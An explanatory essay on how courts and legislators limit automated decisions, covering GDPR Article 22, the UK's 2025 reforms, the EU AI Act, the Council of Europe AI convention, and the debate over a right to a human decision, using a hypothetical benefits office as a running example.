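# When the law requires a human: courts, policymakers and the limits on automated decisions

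## Automated decisions and the law that governs them

An automated decision is one that software makes about a person, using either fixed rules or a model trained on past cases. Credit refusals, tax assessments and welfare awards can all be automated. France restricted such decisions as early as 1978, in its data protection statute, and the European Union followed with a directive in 1995. The most important provision today is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 limits decisions that software makes without human involvement. Older rules on how public bodies must decide, constitutional guarantees and newer statutes on artificial intelligence also apply.

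Government use of AI is still at an early stage. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, cited a 2024 National Audit Office survey in his lecture *The application of public law values and principles in automated governance*. The survey found that few British government bodies used AI widely, but 70% were piloting it or planning to.

### Software that decides and software that advises

Fixed-rule software applies instructions that a programmer wrote in advance. Sales gives the example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills, where a program could check eligibility without any human input. He does not count this as AI. Such software is typically too rigid, and a claimant whose circumstances the programmer did not foresee will get the wrong answer every time. But an official can print the rule, and a court can compare it with the statute.

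In statistical scoring, a developer fits a model to past cases, and the model then gives each new case a number, often the probability that the person will default, reoffend or turn out to be ineligible. Someone must choose the cut-off at which the number has consequences. If the model is complex, officials may be unable to trace why one applicant scored 0.7 and another 0.4, which is commonly called the "black box" problem. Sales sees this as a problem in court too, because an English public body owes the court a duty of candour. It must hand over the material that explains how it reached its decision, which it cannot do if nobody can explain the score.

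Generative models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, produce text in response to a prompt. A caseworker can use one to summarise a file or draft a refusal letter. This may involve no rule or score, but a summary that omits the applicant's medical letter can still determine the outcome of the case.

The legal category of a decision depends for most purposes on the human's role, not on the technology. According to a practitioner's commentary, *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a cash machine's simple if-then rule can produce a decision in the GDPR's sense, while an access system that only compares fingerprints does not, because it evaluates nothing about the person. In decision support, software supplies a score, a ranking or a draft, and a human is supposed to weigh it before deciding. In a solely automated decision, no human takes a real part. Human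 intervention on request happens after an automated decision has been made, when the affected person objects and someone at the institution reviews it. These labels are harder to apply than to define, because a process described as decision support may run for months without anyone exercising judgment.

### The benefits office

In a hypothetical benefits office, a scoring model assesses every application and recommends refusing 200 each week. One officer receives the recommendations with the files and has the power to grant any of the applications. She confirms 198 refusals and grants two.

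On paper, the officer made the 198 refusals. Her 99% agreement rate does not show whether she also made them in substance. If only two of the 200 recommendations were wrong, she found both, and the other 198 confirmations are consistent with careful review. If 20 were wrong, she caught a tenth of the errors and signed 18 mistaken refusals. The office's weekly figures would be identical in both cases. The commentary on Article 22 similarly treats a high adoption rate as an indication, but not conclusive proof, that the software effectively decides.

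The time she has for each file is a better clue. If she does nothing else in a 37.5-hour week, she has 11 minutes and 15 seconds for each of 200 files. That is probably enough to notice a missing bank statement but too little to assess a disputed disability. It would also help to know whether she can see the grounds for a recommendation, and whether she must write a justification only when she departs from the model. People earlier in the process also shape the result. For example, if a manager lowers the cut-off, refusals rise the next week without anyone having opened a file.

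### Where courts meet the question

The benefits office is a public authority. Its powers come from statute, its applicants cannot go to a competitor, and a court can examine whether it acted lawfully (judicial review).

A bank that uses software to refuse loans exercises no public power, so its decisions are generally not open to judicial review. The customer has to rely on data protection, discrimination or consumer law, and may gain less than someone challenging a public body. According to the commentary, a private firm that seriously reconsiders a refusal can still refuse, because it keeps its freedom of contract. The leading European judgment nonetheless concerns the private sector, specifically credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA.

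*Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power* (Gentile, 2026) describes courts as users of automated tools as well as regulators of them. China has had "smart courts" for small civil claims since 2019. American judges can consider the output of COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, when sentencing. In January 2023, a Colombian judge included his exchanges with ChatGPT in a ruling on a child's right to health. Oversight is difficult in these cases because the courts, which would normally correct the decision-maker, are making the decisions themselves. A litigant's main remedy is an appeal, and under the GDPR, data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial capacity.

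### Four bodies of law

A person whom the benefits office has refused might turn to any of four bodies of law, though few countries offer all of them.

Data protection law governs the use of information about people, so it covers both the office and the bank. The applicant can find out what data the office used about her. Where Article 22 applies and its safeguards are available, she can also have a person reconsider the decision. A regulator can order the office to change or stop the process. But welfare law determines whether she qualifies for the benefit, so an office can comply with every data protection rule and still refuse her wrongly.

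Under administrative law, a court reviews how a public body made its decision. Sales sets out the English grounds for review: an error in the process, a decision beyond the body's legal powers, or a decision outside the range of reasonable responses, with proportionality added in some cases. If the applicant wins, the court usually sets the refusal aside and the office decides again, because the judge's role is not to decide whether she should have the money. Where statute provides an appeal to a specialist tribunal, the tribunal can go further and replace the decision. Fair procedure has purposes beyond accuracy. Sales cites Lord Reed's explanation in *Osborne v Parole Board* that it respects people as responsible agents, who should have the chance to participate in decisions about them. These doctrines developed around individual officials who could explain their decisions. Sales takes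 some hope from the way judges adapted them to large bureaucracies, but he thinks automation poses harder problems.

Constitutional due process is mainly an American tool. Under the Fourteenth Amendment a state may not deprive anyone of life, liberty or property without due process of law. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the US Supreme Court applied this to welfare, requiring officials to offer recipients a hearing before cutting off their payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) judges have weighed the private interest at stake against the government's, taking account of the risk of error and how far extra safeguards would reduce it. A hurried officer and an unreliable model both raise that risk. However, this protection may not extend to the benefits office's 200 people, because they are applicants rather than existing recipients. In *Lyng v. Payne* (1986) the Supreme Court noted that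 it had never held that applicants have a protected claim, though several federal appeals courts have recognised one.

AI-specific statutes regulate systems more than individual decisions. The chief example, the EU's AI Act of 2024, imposes extra duties, including human oversight, for "high-risk" systems, such as those public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits. People affected by such systems also gain a right to an explanation under Article 86. According to the commentary, the Act does not authorise any particular automated decision, so an office that complies with it still needs permission from another law. The timetable has also changed. The Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* dates the adoption of amendments on AI to 29 June 2026, and *The National Law Review* reported in July that the high-risk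 duties would now start in December 2027 and August 2028. Outside the EU, the office may face no such statute. When Sales spoke in August 2025, the UK, Canada and Singapore were relying on policies, frameworks and existing regulators.

### The structure of Article 22

Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the "right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016). This includes decisions based on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

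Paragraph 2 contains the exceptions. The controller, which is the organisation responsible for the data, may leave the decision to software if:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards; or
- the person has given explicit consent.

Paragraph 3 sets the safeguards for decisions based on contract or consent. At a minimum, the person must be able to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. If legislation authorises the decision, that legislation must provide the safeguards, and the list in paragraph 3 does not automatically apply. Even when an exception applies, paragraph 4 bars the controller from basing the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or religious belief, without explicit consent or a basis in law that serves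 a substantial public interest. The controller must add safeguards in either case.

Although the provision is worded as a right, the commentary interprets it as a prohibition that applies whether or not anyone invokes it, because organisations could otherwise benefit from people not knowing their rights. A controller relying on an exception also needs one of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data listed in Article 6.

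Whether Article 22 applies to the benefits office depends on whether the officer or the software made the decision. If the officer did, Article 22 does not apply, and the applicant loses the right to demand human intervention on the theory that a human has already decided her claim. If the software did, the office needs an exception. The contract exception is unavailable because a benefit claim is not a contract. Consent is a poor fit too, since it must be free, and the commentary doubts that it is free when a person has to accept the automated procedure to get the service. The remaining exception is legislation that authorises the decision. If the benefit is for disability, the files hold health data, so the office must also satisfy paragraph 4.

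The United Kingdom has reversed this structure. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added Articles 22A to 22D to the British version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). These generally allow a controller to make significant decisions by software alone if it informs the person affected and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The older kind of restriction remains, mainly for sensitive data. On 28 January 2026, the official text still marked these articles as awaiting general commencement.

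The EU may amend its version too, though the 2016 text remains in force for now. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, circulated wording in February 2026 under which solely automated decisions "are allowed when specific conditions are met", and a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed signs that the Council had dropped the changes to the Article's structure. A May draft from the Council of the EU (2026) moved the person's right back to the start of the explanatory recital but appears to have kept the point about contracts. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on 21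 October. Parliament had not agreed its own position by then, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026), and talks cannot begin until it does.

### What a court, a regulator and a guideline can bind

A judgment binds the parties, but its effect on other cases depends on the court. When the Court of Justice of the EU interprets Article 22, national courts across the Union must follow its interpretation. A local court's ruling on the benefits office would settle that case and might persuade judges elsewhere.

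A data protection authority can investigate without waiting for a claimant, and it can issue orders and impose fines. Fines for breaches of Article 22 can reach €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. Each member state decides whether its public bodies can be fined, so the benefits office might face only an order. An order binds only the organisation that receives it, which can challenge it in court.

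Guidelines do not bind regulators or judges. The most influential come from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities. According to the Council of the EU's presidency note *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), even a formal opinion of the Board would not directly bind controllers or national authorities, though it may lead to a binding decision in a particular case. Organisations follow guidance mostly because it indicates what an authority is likely to enforce. Guidance can also be less strict than the law. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a public page from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, says the safeguards "may include" human intervention, but Article 22 requires it for decisions based on contract or consent, and a court would apply the Article.

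British ministers have had a stronger power since 19 June 2025, when the provisions for making regulations under the new UK articles took effect ahead of the rest. Under Article 22D, the Secretary of State can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, that declare whether a described kind of process has meaningful human involvement. If the benefits office were in Leeds, a minister could decide in advance whether an officer who confirms 198 refusals out of 200 has taken part in the decision, and that would apply to every office run the same way.

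## What "human-centric AI" means and what it obliges anyone to do

"Human-centric AI" is the policy principle that AI should serve people and respect their dignity, autonomy and rights. The phrase appears in the first article of the EU's AI Act and in the official commentary on the first binding AI treaty, but neither the Act nor the treaty defines it. The principle can influence how a court reads a law, but the duties of an institution such as the benefits office come almost entirely from more specific rules.

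### From ethics guidelines to a treaty

Governments took up the phrase in 2019. That March, Japan issued its Social Principles of Human-Centric AI. In April, a group of 52 experts appointed by the European Commission published the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI. This non-binding document has seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight".

On agency, the experts wrote that people should be able to make informed decisions about AI systems, and they treated the right in Article 22 of the GDPR as key to this. On oversight, they described a human "in the loop", who can intervene in every decision; a human "on the loop", who monitors the system as it runs; and a human "in command", who decides when and how to use it. They added that intervention in every decision is often neither possible nor desirable, so even this early version of human-centric AI did not require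 a person to be involved in each decision.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. The principles included "human-centred values" and recommended safeguards such as a "capacity for human determination", which a 2024 revision changed to human agency and oversight. Governments that endorse the principles make a political commitment that nobody can enforce in court.

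The AI Act brought the phrase into binding legislation in 2024. Under Article 1, the Act's purpose is to improve the internal market and promote the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, while ensuring a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Recital 27, in the Act's preamble, repeats the experts' first requirement, describing AI as a tool that "serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy" and remains under human control.

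The Council of Europe, which has 46 member states and includes the European Court of Human Rights, is separate from the EU. It chose to address AI through a treaty, the Framework Convention on AI, which it opened for signature in September 2024. Article 7, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), requires each party to "adopt or maintain measures to respect human dignity and individual autonomy". The phrase "human-centric" comes from the Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024), not the treaty's preamble or principles. The report presents Article 7 as part of "human-centric regulation" and warns against reducing people to "mere data points".

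The Convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members (Stoyanova 2025, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe 2026). On 23 October, the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but no ratification other than the EU's. Four more ratifications are therefore needed, and at least three must come from member states because the EU is not a member of the Council of Europe.

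Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) points out that signatories are already legally obliged to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. It also reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the Convention "expressive hard law", meaning that it has the form of binding law but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments gain some reputation by signing and can put off the domestic work. The negotiators chose a loosely worded framework convention partly because, as Stoyanova recounts, a preparatory study expected states to be more willing to bind themselves to one, but two years after the signing ceremony that has yet to happen.

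### When benefit, control and dignity conflict

Recital 27 combines three demands: AI should benefit people, people should stay in control of it, and it should respect each person's dignity. These demands often lead to the same conclusion. For example, a model that refuses disabled claimants for reasons nobody can trace fails all three. But they can conflict, even in a scheme as simple as Sales's example of a grant towards pensioners' electricity bills.

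Suppose 12,000 people apply and 10,000 qualify. A team of officers that decides 400 claims a day would need 30 working days. A program that checks pension and address records could pay 9,800 of the qualifying applicants overnight. It would refuse the other 2,200, including 200 who qualify but whose circumstances the programmer did not foresee, such as pensioners who pay for electricity through a landlord.

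If human-centric means beneficial, there is a strong case that the program qualifies, especially in January. It is less clear whether people remain in control. Officials wrote the rule and can switch the program off, which makes them "in command" in the experts' sense, but no official has judged any claim. If human-centric means respecting dignity, the 9,800 have little reason to complain, and some may prefer an automatic payment to an interview about their finances. The 200 have a real grievance, because the program refused them and had no way to consider their explanations.

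The office could let the program approve payments and send every proposed refusal to an officer. At 400 a day, the officers would finish in five and a half days. I think most people would accept this compromise, but no human would have judged the other 9,800 cases, in which public money is paid out. A legislator who wants an official behind every decision would object, while one who cares most about getting money to cold households would not, and both could call their position human-centric.

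### Agency for the applicant and for the officer

The demand that people stay in control also does not specify which people. The experts' account of oversight concerned those who run a system, while the Council of Europe explains autonomy in terms of the people a system affects, who should have control over its use and impact. Human agency, the capacity to judge and act for oneself, therefore has to cover both the applicant and the officer.

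For the applicant, agency is the power to be heard and to change the outcome. In a passage on democratic participation, the explanatory report distinguishes the capacity to form an opinion and act on it from the capacity to affect decisions made on one's behalf, which it calls influence. An applicant to the benefits office needs both. She must understand the refusal well enough to see what is wrong with it, and her objection must be able to change the outcome.

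For the officer, agency is the power to weigh the evidence and reach a result that differs from the model's. She can lose this power even if no rule takes it away. In its guidance on AI in the justice system, the Council of Europe warns that judges may feel compelled to follow a recommendation because the software seems superior. It considers the pressure greater where judges face a popular vote or risk personal liability. An officer whose manager questions her only when she departs from the model has a similar reason to agree with it. The guidance relies on a principle of "under user control", which means users should be informed and in control of their choices.

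A rule can protect the officer's agency without protecting the applicant's. A statute could give a well-trained officer full authority over every claim and an hour to consider each one, but let the office keep the score secret and decide without hearing from the applicant. The officer could then judge freely, but an applicant whose medical letter never reached the file could not tell her that it was missing.

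The reverse is also possible. Suppose software decides every claim and staff are not allowed to change a score, but applicants can see the data, correct it and have the program run again, or appeal to a tribunal that can replace the decision. Staff no longer judge anything, yet an applicant with a missing letter has a good chance of changing the result. The UK's new articles are closer to this arrangement because they rely on safeguards for the applicant.

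This kind of protection depends on people using it. If the office refuses 200 applicants and ten ask for a review, the other 190 depend on the software having been right. It also usually requires an official who can exercise judgment at some later stage. Applicants who get a hearing still cannot influence the outcome if the reviewer may only confirm the score.

### Purpose, interpretation and duty

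An applicant refused by the benefits office could not win by proving that its system was not human-centric under Article 1 of the AI Act, because that article states the Act's purpose and imposes no duty on the office. She would need an operative provision, such as the right to an explanation in Article 86 or, indirectly, the requirement in Article 14 that humans be able to oversee high-risk systems.

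Article 1 could still affect how a court reads those provisions. The Court of Justice of the EU interprets legislation in light of its purpose, as it did with Article 22 of the GDPR in the SCHUFA case, but the AI Act has several purposes. Article 6(3), for example, exempts some systems from the high-risk category if they do not pose "a significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. The supplier of a tool that only summarises benefit files might claim this exemption. An applicant could cite human-centric AI to argue for a narrow reading, because a summary that omits a medical letter can lead to her being refused the benefit. The supplier could cite uptake and innovation, which appear in the same sentence of Article 1.

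The Framework Convention creates a duty, but Article 7 places it on states and leaves them a great deal of choice. The words "adopt or maintain" allow a government to rely on laws it already has, and according to the explanatory report, the drafters did not intend to create new human rights. A country with sound data protection law and welfare appeals might ratify the treaty and change very little.

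The treaty applies directly to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, so it would cover the benefits office and its contractors. Each party chooses how to deal with other private firms, such as the bank. Norway has declared that it will apply the treaty's principles to them, and Ukraine has declared that it will take "other appropriate measures". The EU will act through the AI Act. A bank customer in the EU who invoked dignity under the treaty's Article 7 would therefore have to rely on the AI Act, which, as Stoyanova observes, mentions dignity and autonomy only in its preamble.

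Later articles of the Convention impose more definite obligations. Under Article 14, parties must ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions that an AI system made or "substantially informed", and that they can complain to an authority. These duties protect the applicant's agency. The officer's agency receives less attention in the binding text, where Article 8 requires "oversight" without specifying that a human must carry it out. The Council of Europe's explanatory report recommends that people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" review decisions before or after they are made. The report may help readers understand the treaty, but it is not an authoritative interpretation.

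Early drafts of the treaty contained a right not to interact with an AI system and a right not to be subject to its decisions, but the final text has neither. A draft from July 2023, excerpted in Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (draft July 2023)* (2023), also named dignity and autonomy in the article on the treaty's purpose, while the adopted Article 1 refers only to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Stoyanova argues that dignity and autonomy could still support a right to refuse an automated decision in some contexts. A government would reply that the negotiators removed that right. Drafting history is only a supplementary guide to a treaty's meaning, so this reply would not settle the matter, but I expect it would carry weight.

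Human rights courts used dignity and autonomy to interpret rights long before anyone applied those ideas to AI. The Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter* cites *Pretty v United Kingdom* (2002) for the principle that personal autonomy underlies the Convention's guarantees. Diane Pretty, who was terminally ill, wanted an assurance that her husband would not be prosecuted for helping her die. The Strasbourg court relied partly on autonomy in accepting that the ban on assisted suicide might interfere with her right to private life. She still lost, because the court found the ban justified to protect vulnerable people.

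In 2020, the District Court of The Hague took a similar approach to software when it held that the legislation behind SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, violated the right to private life. The court drew on a Strasbourg ruling, *S. and Marper v United Kingdom* (2008), under which a state that pioneers a technology bears "special responsibility" for striking the right balance. In both *Pretty* and SyRI, the claimants relied on an established right, and the broader principle helped the judges decide what that right required.

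The Framework Convention could influence the Strasbourg court in the same way, even before it enters into force. In *Demir and Baykara v Turkey* (2008), the court took account of international standards that Turkey had not accepted, because they showed how the law was developing across Europe. The Convention's one ratification is weak evidence of such a development. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the court had not ruled on harm caused by an AI system.

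### Whether the principle is too vague to decide cases

Critics say that a concept like dignity cannot provide the certainty and predictability that law requires, and they prefer more precise legal notions (Zhao and Ren, *The Alignment of Values*, 2025). This objection applies even more strongly to human-centric AI, which combines dignity with benefit and control without ranking the three.

Zhao and Ren reply that dignity works as a guiding principle, helping people define what it means to be human and debate the limits of human authority. Such a principle may explain why a parliament would pass a law on automated decisions, but it gives a judge little help in choosing between two readings of a clause. The Council of Europe offers a more practical defence. The Convention's drafters deliberately made its principles general so that they could apply to changing technology and express "the reason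 behind the rule", and expected existing human rights law to supply the detail.

Stoyanova doubts that human rights law can do this yet, because courts are still working out how it applies to AI. She expects them to look to the Convention's principles for guidance. If she is right, each body of law depends on the other for specifics, and the first people to bring cases will have little idea how the courts will rule.

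How much the vagueness matters depends on the case. Suppose a court has to decide whether an officer's hurried signature makes a refusal a human decision. Control and dignity both favour a reading that requires her to consider the file properly, and a wrongful refusal does not benefit the applicant either. The principle therefore gives the court a reason to prefer that reading, although it does not settle whether 11 minutes is enough. For the electricity grant, the principle supports both immediate payment by software and a slower decision by an officer, so a judge would have to find the answer in the legislation that set up the grant.

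## Arguments for and against a right to a human decision

Many governments, including those of China, Canada and the United States, have endorsed a "right to human decision" in AI ethics guidelines. *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, distinguishes three versions of this right. A law might let people appeal an automated decision to a human reviewer, let them opt out of automation in advance, or prohibit automating certain decisions.

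Any version of the right has to specify when a human takes part. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020) observes that people already shape every automated decision by choosing the data and the outcome to predict. If that were enough, every system would satisfy the right. He therefore takes the right to mean human judgment about a particular person after software has classified her. That judgment can come before a refusal takes effect or on request afterwards.

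Supporters of the right appeal to dignity, accountability, reasons and discretion. Three variations on the benefits office example help test these arguments. In the first, officers get 80 of every 1,000 claims wrong, while a new model gets only 50 wrong. In the second, an officer decides every claim herself but follows a checklist and never reads the letters at the back of the file. In the third, an applicant would rather have software decide because she does not want to describe her illness to a stranger.

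### Judging a person as an individual

The argument from dignity is that the state owes each person respect as an individual. Whoever decides a person's case must therefore try to understand her situation, including anything that distinguishes her from people who look similar on paper. Software cannot do so, on this view, because it sorts her by features she shares with past applicants, so a decision by software alone wrongs her even if the result is correct.

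*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) bases a similar view on "recognition" dignity, which calls for respecting what is particular to each person. According to *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022), a distinctive feature of full automation is that the process usually considers no further information about the person. The public seems to share some of these concerns. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues report three experimental studies of how people perceive automated decisions, in which participants' objections included generalisation and indignity.

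Greater accuracy does not answer the argument, because the wrong it describes does not depend on the result. But keeping the officers means 30 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and someone who loses money she was entitled to may see little respect in that. The officer with the checklist is a bigger problem for the argument, because she is human and understands no more of the applicant's situation than software would. The argument supports attention to the applicant, and it supports a human decision only if the human will give that attention.

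Huq also doubts that people feel more respected by officials than by software. An official is often a hurried stranger, who may discuss an applicant's failings and rank her, or simply dislike her. Huq mentions Woebot, an automated therapist that users found easier to talk to because they did not feel judged. Dignity might entitle an applicant to deal with a human, but it is a poor reason to require an interview if she prefers software for the same reason.

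Huq takes one version of the complaint about generalisation more seriously. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith, in which a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, can reasonably guess that the screen is blue. A friend who walks past and looks has better evidence, because her belief depends on the screen's actual colour. Similarly, a benefits office might use a model to find that 90% of claimants with a certain pattern of bank transfers have hidden income. That could justify checking a claimant's account, but it does not show that she hid anything. If the office penalises everyone who fits the pattern, it penalises honest people too, and the penalty loses its power to deter. Huq replies that deterrence is the state's interest rather than the claimant's, and that most government models make predictions rather than findings about the past.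 But a claimant whom the office wrongly labels a fraud would still have a complaint of her own.

### Someone to answer for the outcome

The argument from accountability has five steps:

1. When a public body takes something from a person, someone must answer for it.
2. Answering for a decision includes accepting blame if it was wrong and facing the consequences.
3. Software cannot accept blame or face consequences.
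4. The programmers and managers behind the software did not decide this particular case.
5. A human must therefore decide it.

The English judge Sir Colin Birss took responsibility in this sense when he used ChatGPT to write part of a judgment in 2023. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes him as saying that he already knew the answer and could recognise whether the software's version was acceptable. An officer with 11 minutes for each file will often be unable to check the software's answer in this way.

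The claim about programmers and managers is the weakest step. The managers chose the model and set the cut-off, so they can answer for its 50 mistakes better than an officer who had no part in either choice. The same is true of whoever wrote the checklist. If the law treats the officer as the decision-maker, the applicant can blame the officer, while whoever wrote the checklist escapes attention. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* makes a related criticism, arguing that Article 22 reflects a misconception about how human judgment works alongside automated systems.

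An applicant who prefers software can have it decide her claim while the head of the office answers for using it. She does not need to excuse the office from accountability, and she cannot, because the office is also accountable to the public.

### Reasons that someone holds

The argument from reasons holds that the state may exercise power over a person only for reasons, that a decision rests on reasons only if its maker holds them, and that software holds none. A reason here is a consideration that someone took to justify the decision. A developer might explain a score by saying that a gap in the applicant's employment raised it, but this identifies only what produced the score. On this view, an explanation that software attaches to a refusal does not mean that the refusal was made for a reason.

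*The Case Against Explainability* (2023) draws on the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw to argue that giving reasons respects both sides of a decision. Coercing people without giving reasons denies their moral agency, and a human decision-maker needs reasons to act as an autonomous person. The paper also describes reason-giving as mainly a way to restrain human judgment through the social pressure of having to justify oneself. Software doesn't feel that pressure, but a supporter of automation could reply that an office can restrain software by testing it.

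Nevada's plan for unemployment benefit appeals shows how hard it can be to tell whose reasons a decision rests on. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason giving without reasoners* (2025) describes a process in which software would analyse the hearing transcript and evidence and recommend a ruling. A human referee would then sign or revise the ruling, and the agency would investigate any discrepancy. The aim was to cut the process from three hours to five minutes. A referee who reads the evidence and agrees with the draft can make its reasons her own, but she would have much less time to do so.

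The argument still applies to the more accurate model, because software could decide 950 of 1,000 claims correctly without anyone at the office having a view on why a particular applicant should be refused. It is weaker against the checklist. An officer who refuses an applicant because her income is above the statutory limit has a good reason, but a fixed-rule program could apply the same reason, which the legislators had when they set the limit. The argument matters most for statistical scores and for questions that require evaluation. An applicant who prefers software may not care why it paid her, but she probably will care why if it refuses, and a court reviewing the refusal will need to know.

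Huq objects that states often act without giving reasons. Police stop people in the street, trial judges rule on evidence and the US Supreme Court declines appeals, all without explanation. An official who gives no reasons may still have some, however. Huq adds that designers build reasons into software in advance when they choose what it should predict and from which data. Those choices explain why the office uses the model, but that explanation is the same for everyone, and an applicant who asks why she was refused wants to know about her own claim.

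### Knowing when not to apply a rule

No legislator can foresee every case, so a rule applied exactly will sometimes defeat its own purpose, as it did for the pensioners who paid for electricity through a landlord. Someone therefore needs the power to depart from the rule, and using that power well requires noticing when an unforeseen fact matters. Software processes only the facts its designers provided for, so according to the argument from discretion, a human must have the power.

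A lower average error rate does not remove this problem. The officers' 80 mistakes may be spread across all kinds of claimants, while 40 of the model's 50 may affect people with the same rare condition, and the model will repeat them next month. The officer with the checklist does not help these people, because she checks only what is on it. An applicant who prefers software gives up little if her case is ordinary, but she may not know if it is unusual.

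Huq replies that the law often fixes in advance which facts are relevant. An applicant whose income is one pound over a strict limit can tell an officer nothing that would entitle her to the money. She could ask for mercy, but nobody has a right to it. Even a vague standard, such as whether a defendant is too dangerous for bail, can turn into a set of predictable sub-rules after thousands of cases. The argument from discretion therefore applies only to decisions in which the law gives officials a choice.

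The claim that only a human could notice an unusual fact has also weakened since Huq wrote. A language model can read a letter whose contents no programmer foresaw, and Nevada's tool was meant to analyse whole hearings. A legislature might still reasonably let only officials set a rule aside, because it can instruct and remove them.

### Huq's case for better machines

Huq's article discusses Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. Huq finds the case troubling but thinks it can mislead, because a legal system should be concerned with all the wrongful decisions a process produces.

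He argues that American due process requires a procedure that keeps the risk of error acceptably low across all cases, and has never guaranteed each person a correct result. He believes software will often make fewer mistakes than people at tasks both can perform, so an extra human check could cause more errors than it corrects. He calls this "undue process", a term he borrows from the legal scholar Adam Samaha.

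Huq's main example is criminal sentencing. The federal sentencing guidelines worked like a simple algorithm until 2005, when the Supreme Court gave judges more freedom to depart from them. Differences in sentencing between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and some studies found that racial disparities also grew. Huq also cites studies in which probation officers made risk predictions less accurate by overriding them. The introduction to *A Right to a Human Decision* describes a case outside the courts. In 2018 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a model that located defective water pipes, and the people who took over found far fewer.

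The office could limit human review to applicants it has refused, but Huq expects people with weak claims to appeal too, and wealth or education may be a better predictor than merit of who appeals. Suppose software refuses 200 applicants, 20 of them wrongly, and 40 appeal, ten of whom have good claims. A reviewer who judges 70% of both good and weak claims correctly would approve seven of the ten but wrongly approve nine of the other 30, leaving the office with 22 wrong decisions instead of 20. If she were right 80% of the time, she would approve eight of the ten and wrongly approve six others, leaving 18 wrong decisions. With these numbers, review reduces errors only if she is right more than 75% of the time.

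Huq would rather spend the money on auditing models and improving their data, because a better model helps everyone it assesses, while a successful appeal helps only one person. Automation also makes it cheaper for a state to act against people, and large institutions are best placed to use it, but Huq doubts that individuals exercising a right one at a time could correct this imbalance of power.

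Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. Statisticians call a model well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the people it scores at 0.7 turn out to be ineligible. Huq's standard is broader. The software should not rely on flawed training data, and it should meet common industry standards and respect due process, privacy and equality. He acknowledges that lawyers still have to work out when software meets the last three requirements. He would also bar machines from making decisions that lack enough past data or a measurable outcome, and decisions with an ethical component, which include many that courts make.

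The law professor Cary Coglianese supports Huq in *A Right to a Better Decision*, published in The Regulatory Review. He argues that prejudice is very hard to remove from people, whereas engineers can in principle correct a model's bias mathematically. Some claimants wait years for an official's decision, and overloaded agencies can treat people coldly. He thinks many people would prefer an automated system, and that the public may eventually demand a right to a machine decision.

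### How far the objections reach

Huq's calculation depends on how much each kind of error matters. If wrongly refusing a disabled claimant is twice as bad as wrongly paying someone else, even the reviewer who is right 70% of the time is worth having, because the seven refusals she corrects count for 14 and the nine mistaken payments count for nine. Huq rightly warns that mistaken payments have a cost, since the money could have gone to someone in need. But someone has to decide how the two errors compare, and Huq himself says that kind of moral judgment is not for machines.

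His alternative requires similar judgments. As he notes, the common measures of false positives conflict, so a developer who equalises one between racial groups will make another unequal. A right to equal treatment by software would therefore be incomplete until someone chose the measure.

Solove and Matsumi (2023) object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the argument from human failings overlooks the special emotional and moral considerations involved in deciding about people. This is a good reply to anyone who treats a welfare claim purely as a prediction problem. It is less effective against Huq, who already excludes moral decisions, although he and his critics may disagree about which decisions are moral.

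The right to a well-calibrated machine would also do little for Catherine Taylor. Huq thinks the most pertinent question is whether a flawed system classified her, and an agency whose system was right 95% of the time could say the system was sound. Taylor would still have no housing assistance because of a mistake that one person could find by checking. Auditing the model and correcting her file may compete for the same budget, but the agency can do both.

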